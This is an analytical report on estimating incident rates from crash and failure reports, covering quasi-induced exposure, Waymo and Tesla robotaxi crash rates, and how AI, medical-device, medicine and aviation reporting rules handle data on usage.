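The odds ratio works best when the control reports rise and fall with use. In road safety research, innocent drivers in crashes are a good candidate for the control group. When a careless driver hits another car, the victim is more or less whoever happened to be there, so these drivers form a rough sample of the traffic. Researchers have used this idea, called quasi-induced exposure, since the late 1960s, according to *Quasi-induced exposure revisited*.

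Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, give the formula:

relative involvement = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of innocent drivers

Suppose there are 1,000 crashes between two vehicles, each with one driver at fault. Van drivers are at fault in 80 and innocent in 40. Their relative involvement is 8% ÷ 4% = 2, so they cause twice as many crashes as you would expect from their presence on the road. The calculation reduces to 80 ÷ 40 because every crash has one at-fault driver and one innocent driver. If vans drove half as far in the same conditions, both counts would halve and the ratio would still be 2.

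Several studies have checked whether innocent drivers represent the traffic. *Validating the representativeness assumption of the quasi-induced exposure method* (2021) compared them with drivers counted in a national American roadside survey. The two groups did not differ significantly by sex or vehicle type, and their ages were roughly similar. *Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019), which used fatal crashes and the same survey, also found a good match for innocent drivers in crashes of three or more vehicles, excluding the first innocent driver in each crash.

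*Validation of quasi-induced exposure representativeness assumption among young drivers* (2015) found that young New Jersey drivers who were not at fault had a similar mix of ages, sexes and vehicles in two-vehicle crashes and in crashes involving three or more vehicles. This is weaker support because both groups come from crash records and might be unrepresentative in the same way.

The method is less reliable for particular kinds of crash. Zhang and colleagues examined 114,666 two-vehicle crashes in Michigan in 2014. They found that heavy vehicles were 12% of the innocent parties when the other driver was going too fast, but only 4% when the other driver failed to yield. Both percentages are supposed to estimate the share of heavy vehicles in traffic, yet using the second instead of the first would triple the estimate of heavy vehicles' relative involvement.

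Someone also has to decide who was at fault. Police rarely cite a driver who died, and they may be more willing to cite a drunk or unlicensed driver who did not cause the crash. Jang avoided the question of fault by looking only at rear-end crashes and recording which vehicle hit the other. Driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers.

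The low ratio could mean that automated vehicles rarely run into the car ahead, or that other drivers often run into them. If sudden braking doubled the number of times an automated vehicle was hit, the corrected ratio would be 0.24, still far below the human one. Jang found no sign of bias from sudden braking, because automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. That is a weak test, since a vehicle that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

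Companies write the crash descriptions, and their wording can affect the result. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions and compared its answers with separate data on which parts of the vehicles touched. Those data showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one in 26 crashes, but the model gave the same answer for only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact data for the main estimate.

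A 2025 change in American reporting rules makes the method harder to apply to newer crashes. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the expected damage was $1,000 or less, unless the crash was serious in some other way. NHTSA wanted to filter out many of the crashes in which the automated vehicle was stationary, but this method uses those crashes to measure exposure.

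Suppose a fleet hits other vehicles 10 times a year and other vehicles hit it 80 times, with minor damage in 40 of those cases. The ratio is 10 ÷ 80 = 0.125 under the old rules. If the company stops reporting the 40 minor cases, the ratio doubles to 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, although the vehicles drive as before. An analyst can avoid this by counting only serious crashes, which companies must still report, in both periods, but this leaves fewer crashes to analyze. Jang's main comparison covers 2021 to 2024, before the change, and uses only serious crashes for the rear-end ratio.

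Quasi-induced exposure can show whether a group of vehicles causes more crashes than its share of traffic would suggest. It cannot give crashes per mile, and it leaves out crashes with no innocent driver, such as when a car hits a tree. It has no obvious equivalent for chatbots. An analyst would need reports whose number depends only on how much people use each chatbot, such as complaints about a power cut that affects every company's servers. Incident databases do not normally collect such reports.

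### Before and after an update

An analyst can compare failure reports from before and after a model update within one product, whose users and publicity may change little from month to month. Suppose a chatbot had 40 reported failures in the eight weeks before an update and 20 in the eight weeks after it. If use and reporting stayed the same, the failure rate halved, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.86 for the ratio of the new rate to the old. A fall in use alone would explain the result only if use had halved, which the analyst could probably rule out from web traffic.

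Something other than the update may still have lowered the count, such as school holidays or journalists moving on to another subject. A similar chatbot that did not change can help correct for this. If its reports fell from 50 to 40 over the same weeks, reports about chatbots in general may have fallen by a fifth. The corrected ratio for the updated chatbot is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.63, but the interval now runs from 0.32 to 1.2, so the update may have made no difference.

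Developers also tend to act after something has gone wrong. If a chatbot averages 30 reported failures every eight weeks and its developer releases an update after an unlucky period with 40, the next count will probably be closer to 30 even if the update does nothing. A longer record from before the update would show that 40 was unusually high. Late reports can also make an update look more effective than it was, because earlier failures have had more time to be reported. The analyst should therefore sort incidents by the date they happened and allow the same time for reports to arrive for each period.

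These comparisons require the analyst to know which version was running. The AI incident collections that Turri and Dzombak compared did not record the version, but American crash reports do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) collected 648 reports about Waymo vehicles between June 2025 and April 2026 and sorted them into three software versions after standardizing the version names.

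Crash counts for the three versions would not show which was safest, because the amount of driving changed over those months. The pricing study estimates about 116 million miles in four cities, an average of 10.5 million a month. Waymo's published totals rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, which suggests roughly 15 million a month or more. A version that ran in early 2026 would therefore have had more crashes per month than one from the previous summer, even if the two were equally safe. Crash counts would also depend on the city, since a version that drove mostly in San Francisco faced different traffic from one that drove mostly in Phoenix.

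A before-and-after comparison can show whether reported failures changed around the time of an update, but not how often either version fails or whether a competitor's product is safer. To find out whether the update caused the change, the developer could give the new version to a random half of users while the rest kept the old one. Holidays, news coverage and growth in use would then affect both halves alike. Outsiders could use incident reports to compare the two versions only if the developer revealed which one each affected person had.

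## Robotaxi crashes with and without published mileage

Regulators in the United States can only partly see how much autonomous vehicles are used, although Santoro regards these vehicles as the one field where regulators do have usage data. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, but not mileage, and Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that regularly publishes how far its cars drive. Analysts can therefore calculate a fairly reliable crash rate for Waymo, but only a rough one for Tesla.

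### The Standing General Order

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under an instruction called the Standing General Order. It applies to companies that the agency names, 106 of them in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The rules distinguish between automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems, which need an attentive human. The current rules come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025:

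| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage, probably over $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle was alone or hit something | Report the next month | No report |
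| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the allegation, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. Robotaxis send their operators detailed data, so the operators learn about most crashes quickly. The reporting fraction for robotaxis is therefore probably high. It is lower for driver assistance, because a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car.

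The 2025 amendment made the crash counts harder to compare over time. Earlier versions required companies to report any physical contact, however slight, and required every company involved in a crash to report it. Now one report per crash is usually enough. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency also began to sort crashes by the type of automation in use rather than the type installed, and it was still correcting reports in which companies had confused the two.

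No version of the order has required companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement in May 2026, although it can request the figure when it investigates a company. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, more than five times the number that Mengesha and colleagues took from its data for 2025. Without mileage, nobody will be able to tell from the reports alone whether such an increase comes from more driving or worse driving.

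### Waymo's crash rate

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, combined Waymo's mileage with the federal crash reports. Per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06.

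Most of the work went into making the two numbers comparable. Companies had to report tiny scrapes, while human drivers often leave even serious crashes unreported. An earlier American study estimated that the police never hear about more than half of all crashes, including about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore reduced the robotaxi reports in several steps:

| Step | Number left |
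|---|---|
| Reports for July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

The researchers chose the 159 crashes by reading each description and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed. They classed 80 of the 159 as clear cases and the other 79 as "maybe".

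The crash rate for human drivers came from police records and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas. It excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
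| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers did, but this hardly affects the result. If human drivers had divided their miles among the cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67% lower.

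Dividing all the crashes in the data by mileage would have given the wrong answer. Before the police test, the data contained 372 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Over 50 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, which looks 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have given 0.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate can therefore vary by a factor of 15 depending on how a crash is defined.

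Teoh and colleagues counted 17% of the 372 crashes as police-reportable. Waymo would have matched the human rate at 55%, or 203 crashes, so the researchers' judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the clear cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the crashes they had rejected. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. But they had rejected 577 crashes, so even 16% is a large number. The three percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the rate rises from 1.28 to about 1.7, still 59% below the human rate. (Police involvement does not always lead to a crash report, so this may be too high.)

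### Exceptions and newer figures

The Austin result shows very little, because it depends on two crashes. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate there runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Crashes with cyclists were also 19% more common for Waymo than for human drivers, but there were only three.

Injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, partly because many of the cars had nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty. Having no passengers to hurt is a real benefit, but it does not show that the software drives better. Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier roads. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. However, nobody has published Waymo's mileage by speed limit.

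Even the mileage of human drivers is uncertain. In Phoenix, the government's estimate fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024 while police-reported crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate appeared to rise from 4.56 to 5.55. In San Francisco, estimated mileage rose by 29% and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the states report mileage, but found that this made little difference to their conclusions.

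Waymo said the IIHS study validated its analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). After 170 million miles, Waymo claimed that its cars had 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports this claim, along with complaints from some safety advocates that the data is incomplete. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

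If both percentages measure the same thing, Waymo's serious crash rate fell from 8% of the human rate to 5%. But serious crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer could account for the change. In the IIHS data, only two of Waymo's 64 crashes caused an injury that the company classed as serious.

### Cruise and the missing mileage

The same federal reports include 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that took the cars off the road in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data for Cruise, so they did not calculate a crash rate.

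Break-even analysis suggests that Cruise did worse than Waymo. Cruise had 38 of these crashes in 2023, mostly in San Francisco, where Waymo had 2.44 per million miles. To match that rate, Cruise would have needed about 16 million driverless miles in ten months, while Waymo drove 9.1 million across all its cities in the full year. This evidence is weak because Waymo's San Francisco rate is based on only six crashes.

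### Tesla in Austin

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025, with an employee in each car to monitor its driving. In February 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that the cars had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. Electrek took the crash count from the federal reports. For the mileage, it used a chart in Tesla's financial results, which it read as showing about 700,000 miles by November 2025, and added an estimate for the weeks up to mid-January.

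Electrek had earlier given a figure of about 500,000 miles for the same month. If that was right, and the cars then covered another 100,000 miles by mid-January, the total was 600,000 miles, or one crash every 43,000 miles. The chart may also leave out miles driven without a paying passenger. If it does, both estimates understate the mileage and overstate the crash rate.

Chance adds more uncertainty to the crash rate than the conflicting mileage totals do. For 14 crashes, the 95% Poisson interval is 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, that is between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000. The ends of this range differ by a factor of three, while the two mileage totals differ by a third.

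None of these rates is directly comparable with the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million, but nobody has removed the minor ones from the count the way Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July the company claimed that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, no notable incidents in 380,000 miles gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of 7.9 per million miles, or one every 127,000 miles.

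How impressive this is depends on what "notable" means. The table shows how likely human drivers in Austin would be to cover the same distance without an incident, using the rates from the IIHS study:

| Meaning of "notable" | Human crashes per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 3.48 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Crash with an injury | 1.42 | 0.5 | 58% |

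If Tesla meant injuries, ordinary drivers would have had the same record over the same distance more often than not. Tesla would need to drive about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash before the upper bound on its injury crash rate fell to the human rate.

The claim is also consistent with the cars having crashed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a blogger critical of Tesla, reports three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal data, so at least six happened before Tesla's announcement.

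### Tesla's record by late 2026

By the end of September 2026, Motorhead's count had reached 43 crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. The post gives the driverless cars' mileage as "nearly 2 million miles", without a source. Using that figure, the 24 driverless crashes amount to about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 18 that accounts only for chance.

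Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes per million miles before the police test was applied, under older rules that covered more minor crashes. Tesla's rate is therefore probably higher, but the evidence is weak. Teoh and colleagues removed events that were not real crashes from Waymo's count, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's. Even without that correction, the two rates would be equal if Tesla's cars had driven 3.2 million miles rather than 2 million.

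Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have increased faster than its mileage. Driverless crashes rose from three in July to nine in August, then fell to six in September. But if the cars had driven about 500,000 miles by the end of July, they drove another 1.5 million in August and September, and the crash rate fell from 18 per million miles (9 in 0.5 million) to 10 (15 in 1.5 million). With so few crashes, the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.24 to 1.3, so the rate may have fallen a lot or risen slightly. The mileage figures may also not be comparable, since a fourfold increase in total miles in two months is very fast.

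In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving, usually after the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automation as engaged in all five. An analyst studying only the software might leave these crashes out, but one studying the service should include them, because the service depends on remote drivers when the software gets stuck.

Tesla has also introduced the Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi. It has had eight reported crashes, four without a human supervisor and four with one (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). They range from contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph to a crash at 53 mph in Florida with unknown injuries. Without separate mileage for the Cybercab, these crashes do not show whether it is safer than Tesla's other robotaxis.

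### A rate for the whole industry

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the crash rate of automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. They counted 537 crashes in the federal data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage for 2024 by interpolating between an industry association's running totals, which were 44 million miles for mid-2023, 70 million for mid-2024 and 145 million for May 2025. They expected growth to accelerate after May 2025, so for the rest of the year they used figures from Waymo, which had driven about 170 million miles by December. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry total, 49% from mileage and 68% from crash reports, which give totals of 347 million and 250 million miles. They settled on about 300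 million and subtracted the roughly 113 million driven before 2025 to get the mileage for 2025.

Waymo's share of the industry's miles was probably higher than 49%. Waymo had driven 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and reached 100 million in July 2025. If its mileage grew steadily between those dates, it had driven nearly 90 million miles by late May 2025, about 60% of the association's 145 million. If Waymo's share was also 60% for 2025 as a whole, the industry drove about 170 million miles that year and had 6.0 crashes per million miles.

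Uncertainty about Waymo's share of the industry's miles is not enough on its own to reverse the fall in the rate. Waymo drove about 121 million miles in 2025. Even if it had driven every mile, the rate would have been 8.5 per million miles, still below 9.4.

The change in reporting rules is a bigger problem. Waymo's totals suggest that about 63% of the year's driving took place after 16 June, when companies no longer had to report many minor crashes. If the new rules removed a share *d* of the reports that companies would previously have filed, the rate under the old rules would have been

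corrected rate = published rate ÷ (1 − 0.63 × *d*)

The table combines this correction with different assumptions about mileage. Its rates are for 2025, in crashes per million miles. The comparable rate for 2024 is 9.4.

| Mileage assumption for 2025 | No reports removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo has 49% of total mileage | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Published estimate | 5.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
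| Waymo has 68% of total mileage | 7.5 | 8.8 | **10.9** |
| Waymo drove every mile in 2025 | 8.5 | **10.0** | **12.3** |

The figures in bold are increases. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about two thirds of reports if we use the published mileage, or one third if we use a 68% share for Waymo.

The IIHS data suggest that the damage threshold could remove at most about 72% of reports. In 528 of the 736 crashes, the automated vehicle was not the striking vehicle and the researchers considered the crash too minor for a police report. The true share is probably well below that, because a light knock can damage a sensor worth more than $1,000, and companies must still report any crash in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

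Duplicate reports may exaggerate the fall further. Teoh and colleagues counted 362 crashes for 2024 after removing duplicates and events that did not qualify, while Mengesha and colleagues used 537. Using the smaller count would lower the 2024 rate from 9.4 to 6.4. The 2025 count would shrink too, but probably by a smaller proportion, because companies filed fewer duplicates after June.

Mengesha and colleagues' classifier gave a 91% weight to "mitigating", which means that driving increased but crashes per mile fell. They used an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts because the data came from an official source. But if the new rules removed half of the reports, the 2025 count would be too low by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for this lowers the weight for "mitigating" to about 33% and raises "unclassifiable" from 7% to 56%.

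An analyst could largely avoid the problem by counting only crashes that companies had to report both before and after June 2025, such as those where an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. Monthly counts would also help, because a sudden drop in reported minor crashes in the second half of June would show roughly how many reports the new rules removed. Neither approach would supply the missing mileage for companies other than Waymo.

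## What reporting rules require about use

Robotaxi operators in the United States must report crashes but not mileage. Similarly, AI incident laws set out which failures a company must report and how quickly, but rarely require it to report how much people use the system. By contrast, makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft engines must report use, and online platforms in the EU must publish user numbers.

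### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to DATUREX's *Art. 73 AI Act*, the provider, usually the developer, must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the product safety regulator) of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* gives the deadline as 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 for widespread or especially severe incidents.

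The European Commission's draft form for these reports, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the system's EU database number and software version. The incident collections that Turri and Dzombak compared had neither field, so reports made on it would be much easier to link to a register.

The only field about numbers of people is "Estimated number of users affected", which measures the size of the failure rather than the amount of use. Suppose a faulty update makes hiring software wrongly reject 400 applicants. The form would not show whether they were 40% of 1,000 applicants screened that month or 0.04% of a million. It is also unclear whom the provider should count, because the software's users are employers and the people it harms are applicants.

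National authorities must pass the reports on to the Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Before this change, Santoro expected the duty to take effect in August 2026, as did the Commission when it released the draft form.

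Article 73 is in a different chapter, which lawmakers did not postpone. According to the wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition of high-risk applies, so providers probably have nothing to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when lawmakers agreed on the postponement.

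The exemption for systems already on the market also covers new units of the same model, as long as the design does not change significantly. A popular product could therefore gain users for years without its provider having to report incidents.

The July regulation also changed who receives some reports. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The provider of a high-risk system inside a very large online platform or search engine will too.

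Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after sale. These data could include how much the products are used, but providers do not have to send them to anyone routinely. Mengesha and colleagues note that the article does not set a method of analysis. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could include a measure of use.

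### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission released a separate form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

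Most bad chatbot replies would not have to be reported under either article. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 55 covers a reply only if it contributes to serious harm. Few of the estimated 4 million bad replies to Americans who discussed suicide or self-harm in 2025 would have qualified, even if the conversations had taken place in Europe.

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes, among other things, how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. This provision does not specify a unit or require a number, so a developer could presumably write that people use the model mainly for programming and office work.

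Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The code's examples of suitable methods include privacy-preserving analysis of logs, which could produce the counts an analyst needs, such as the number of conversations about medicine doses. But a developer may choose other methods, such as user feedback or bug bounties. The code also accepts a label such as "moderate" as an estimate of risk, so a developer can comply without calculating a failure rate.

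The EU's AI Act lists the number of registered users among the criteria the Commission uses to decide which models pose a systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach". The Commission could therefore count a model's users to decide whether its developer must report incidents, and then receive the incident reports without an updated count.

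### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Developers do not have to include how much the model is used.

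The law has a very high threshold for harm. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Some smaller events also count, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The law would not normally cover a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts individual reports from California's public records law, but the emergency office must produce an annual summary. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary. Mengesha and colleagues describe SB 53 as having no public disclosure requirement, which is right only for individual reports.

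The summary will combine incidents and leave out names, so readers will not be able to tell which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) noted. If the summary shows eight incidents in a year, an analyst who knows exactly how many people used ChatGPT that year still cannot calculate an incident rate for it, because any number of the eight may involve other models.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, according to CIO Dive. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says this deadline survived negotiations that weakened other parts of the bill. As in California, the reports describe the incident but not how widely people use the model. Governor Kathy Hochul also promised annual reports from a new state oversight office when she announced the law.

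Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include China, where companies that offer generative AI must report illegal content to the government. That rule covers a system's output, whether or not it harms anyone.

### Crisis referrals by companion chatbots

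California has a separate law, SB 243, for companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year. The office must post the data online.

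An operator cannot include its number of users or conversations in the report. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* allows "only the information listed", which is the number of referrals and the operator's protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The operator could publish usage figures elsewhere, but the section does not specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only in California, so an analyst might not know which number of users to divide the referrals by.

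A referral also usually means that a safeguard worked. Suppose 100,000 conversations a year call for a referral and a chatbot gives a referral in half of them. If its developer raises that share to 90%, the reported number of referrals rises from 50,000 to 90,000, while the number of failures falls from 50,000 to 10,000. A reader who took referrals as a measure of harm would conclude that the chatbot had become much more dangerous.

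New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts but does not require them to report how often they do so.

### Patients exposed to a medicine

EU law requires companies to report how much a medicine is used along with its safety data. Under Article 107b of Directive 2001/83/EC, a company's periodic safety reports must include its sales volume, any prescription data it has and an estimate of the number of people exposed to the drug. By default, the company reports every six months for the drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two and every three years after that. The European Medicines Agency publishes regulators' conclusions from these reports but does not routinely publish the reports.

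The international guideline ICH E2C(R2) explains how to estimate exposure. A company should give the number of patients if it can. Otherwise it may use patient-days or prescriptions, and it should use doses or tonnes sold only if it has nothing better. It must explain its method, and where possible give separate figures by age, sex, dose, region and reason for use. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company might report the number of conversations about a particular subject if it can, the number of all conversations if it can't, and the number of subscriptions only as a last resort.

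The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab shows why the breakdown matters. It can cause PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. In 2012, Bloomgren and colleagues reported 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. American patients could get the drug only by enrolling in a monitoring programme, so its manufacturer had an unusually good count of them.

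Risk varied widely around the average. Patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML had a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000. The risk was about 11 per 1,000, at least 120 times higher, for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. In January 2012 the FDA added antibody status to the drug's label as a risk factor, and doctors could use a blood test to help decide who should take it. Without data on use, regulators could have seen that most cases followed long treatment, but not whether long treatment was riskier or just common.

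### Devices sold and how often people use them

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has a similar rule. Article 86 requires manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices to write periodic safety reports. These must give sales volume, an estimate of the size and other characteristics of the population using the device and, "where practicable", how often people use it. Manufacturers update the reports at least once a year for higher-risk devices and every two years for medium-risk ones. They submit reports on implants and the highest-risk devices for independent review and give regulators the rest on request, but the public does not normally see any of them.

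Sales figures are a better measure of use for implants than for reusable machines, but an internet-connected scanner can count its own examinations.

This rule already covers much of medical AI, because software that helps diagnose patients is generally a medium- or high-risk device. A company that sells an AI system for reading X-rays in the EU has to tell reviewers or regulators how widely people use it, but a seller of hiring software does not. The AI Act largely leaves incidents with medical devices to the device rules. Under the Act, *Article 73* requires manufacturers of these devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

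The EU reports are confidential, so the best public example of a decision that drew on sales data comes from elsewhere. Some women with textured breast implants develop a rare cancer of the immune system. Loch-Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) compared cases in Australia and New Zealand with each manufacturer's sales and found that the risk was about 14 times as high with Allergan's Biocell implants as with Siltex, a competing textured implant.

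In July 2019, the FDA asked Allergan to recall its Biocell products, and Allergan withdrew them worldwide. By then 481 of the 573 known cases worldwide involved the company's implants, but that might only have been because it sold more of them. The FDA also estimated that the risk with Biocell was about six times the risk with other manufacturers' textured implants on the American market. The two ratios differ a good deal, partly because the comparison groups differ, but Allergan's implants come out higher in both.

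### American device reports without a denominator

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. The reports do not have to include data on sales or use. The FDA publishes them in its MAUDE database and warns against calculating rates from them. The EU, by contrast, collects data on use but keeps it confidential.

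CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. Requiring manufacturers to report helps capture more incidents, but they can report only what they learn from hospitals and patients.

When reports don't show how much a system was used, researchers can sometimes find an estimate elsewhere. Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) collected 10,624 MAUDE reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Both the number of reports and the number of operations had grown rapidly. They divided the deaths and injuries by the estimated number of robotic procedures and found that the rate had stayed fairly constant, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

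Calculating this rate was possible largely because one company dominated the market and told its investors how many procedures surgeons performed with its robots. The rate still covers only reported harm, so a growing reluctance to report could have hidden a rise in actual harm.

### Flight hours, departures and engine hours

Large American airlines must report their traffic to the Department of Transportation every month, including the number of departures and the hours flown by each type of aircraft. They must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately. The Board uses the traffic and accident reports to publish accident rates per 100,000 departures and per 100,000 flight hours.

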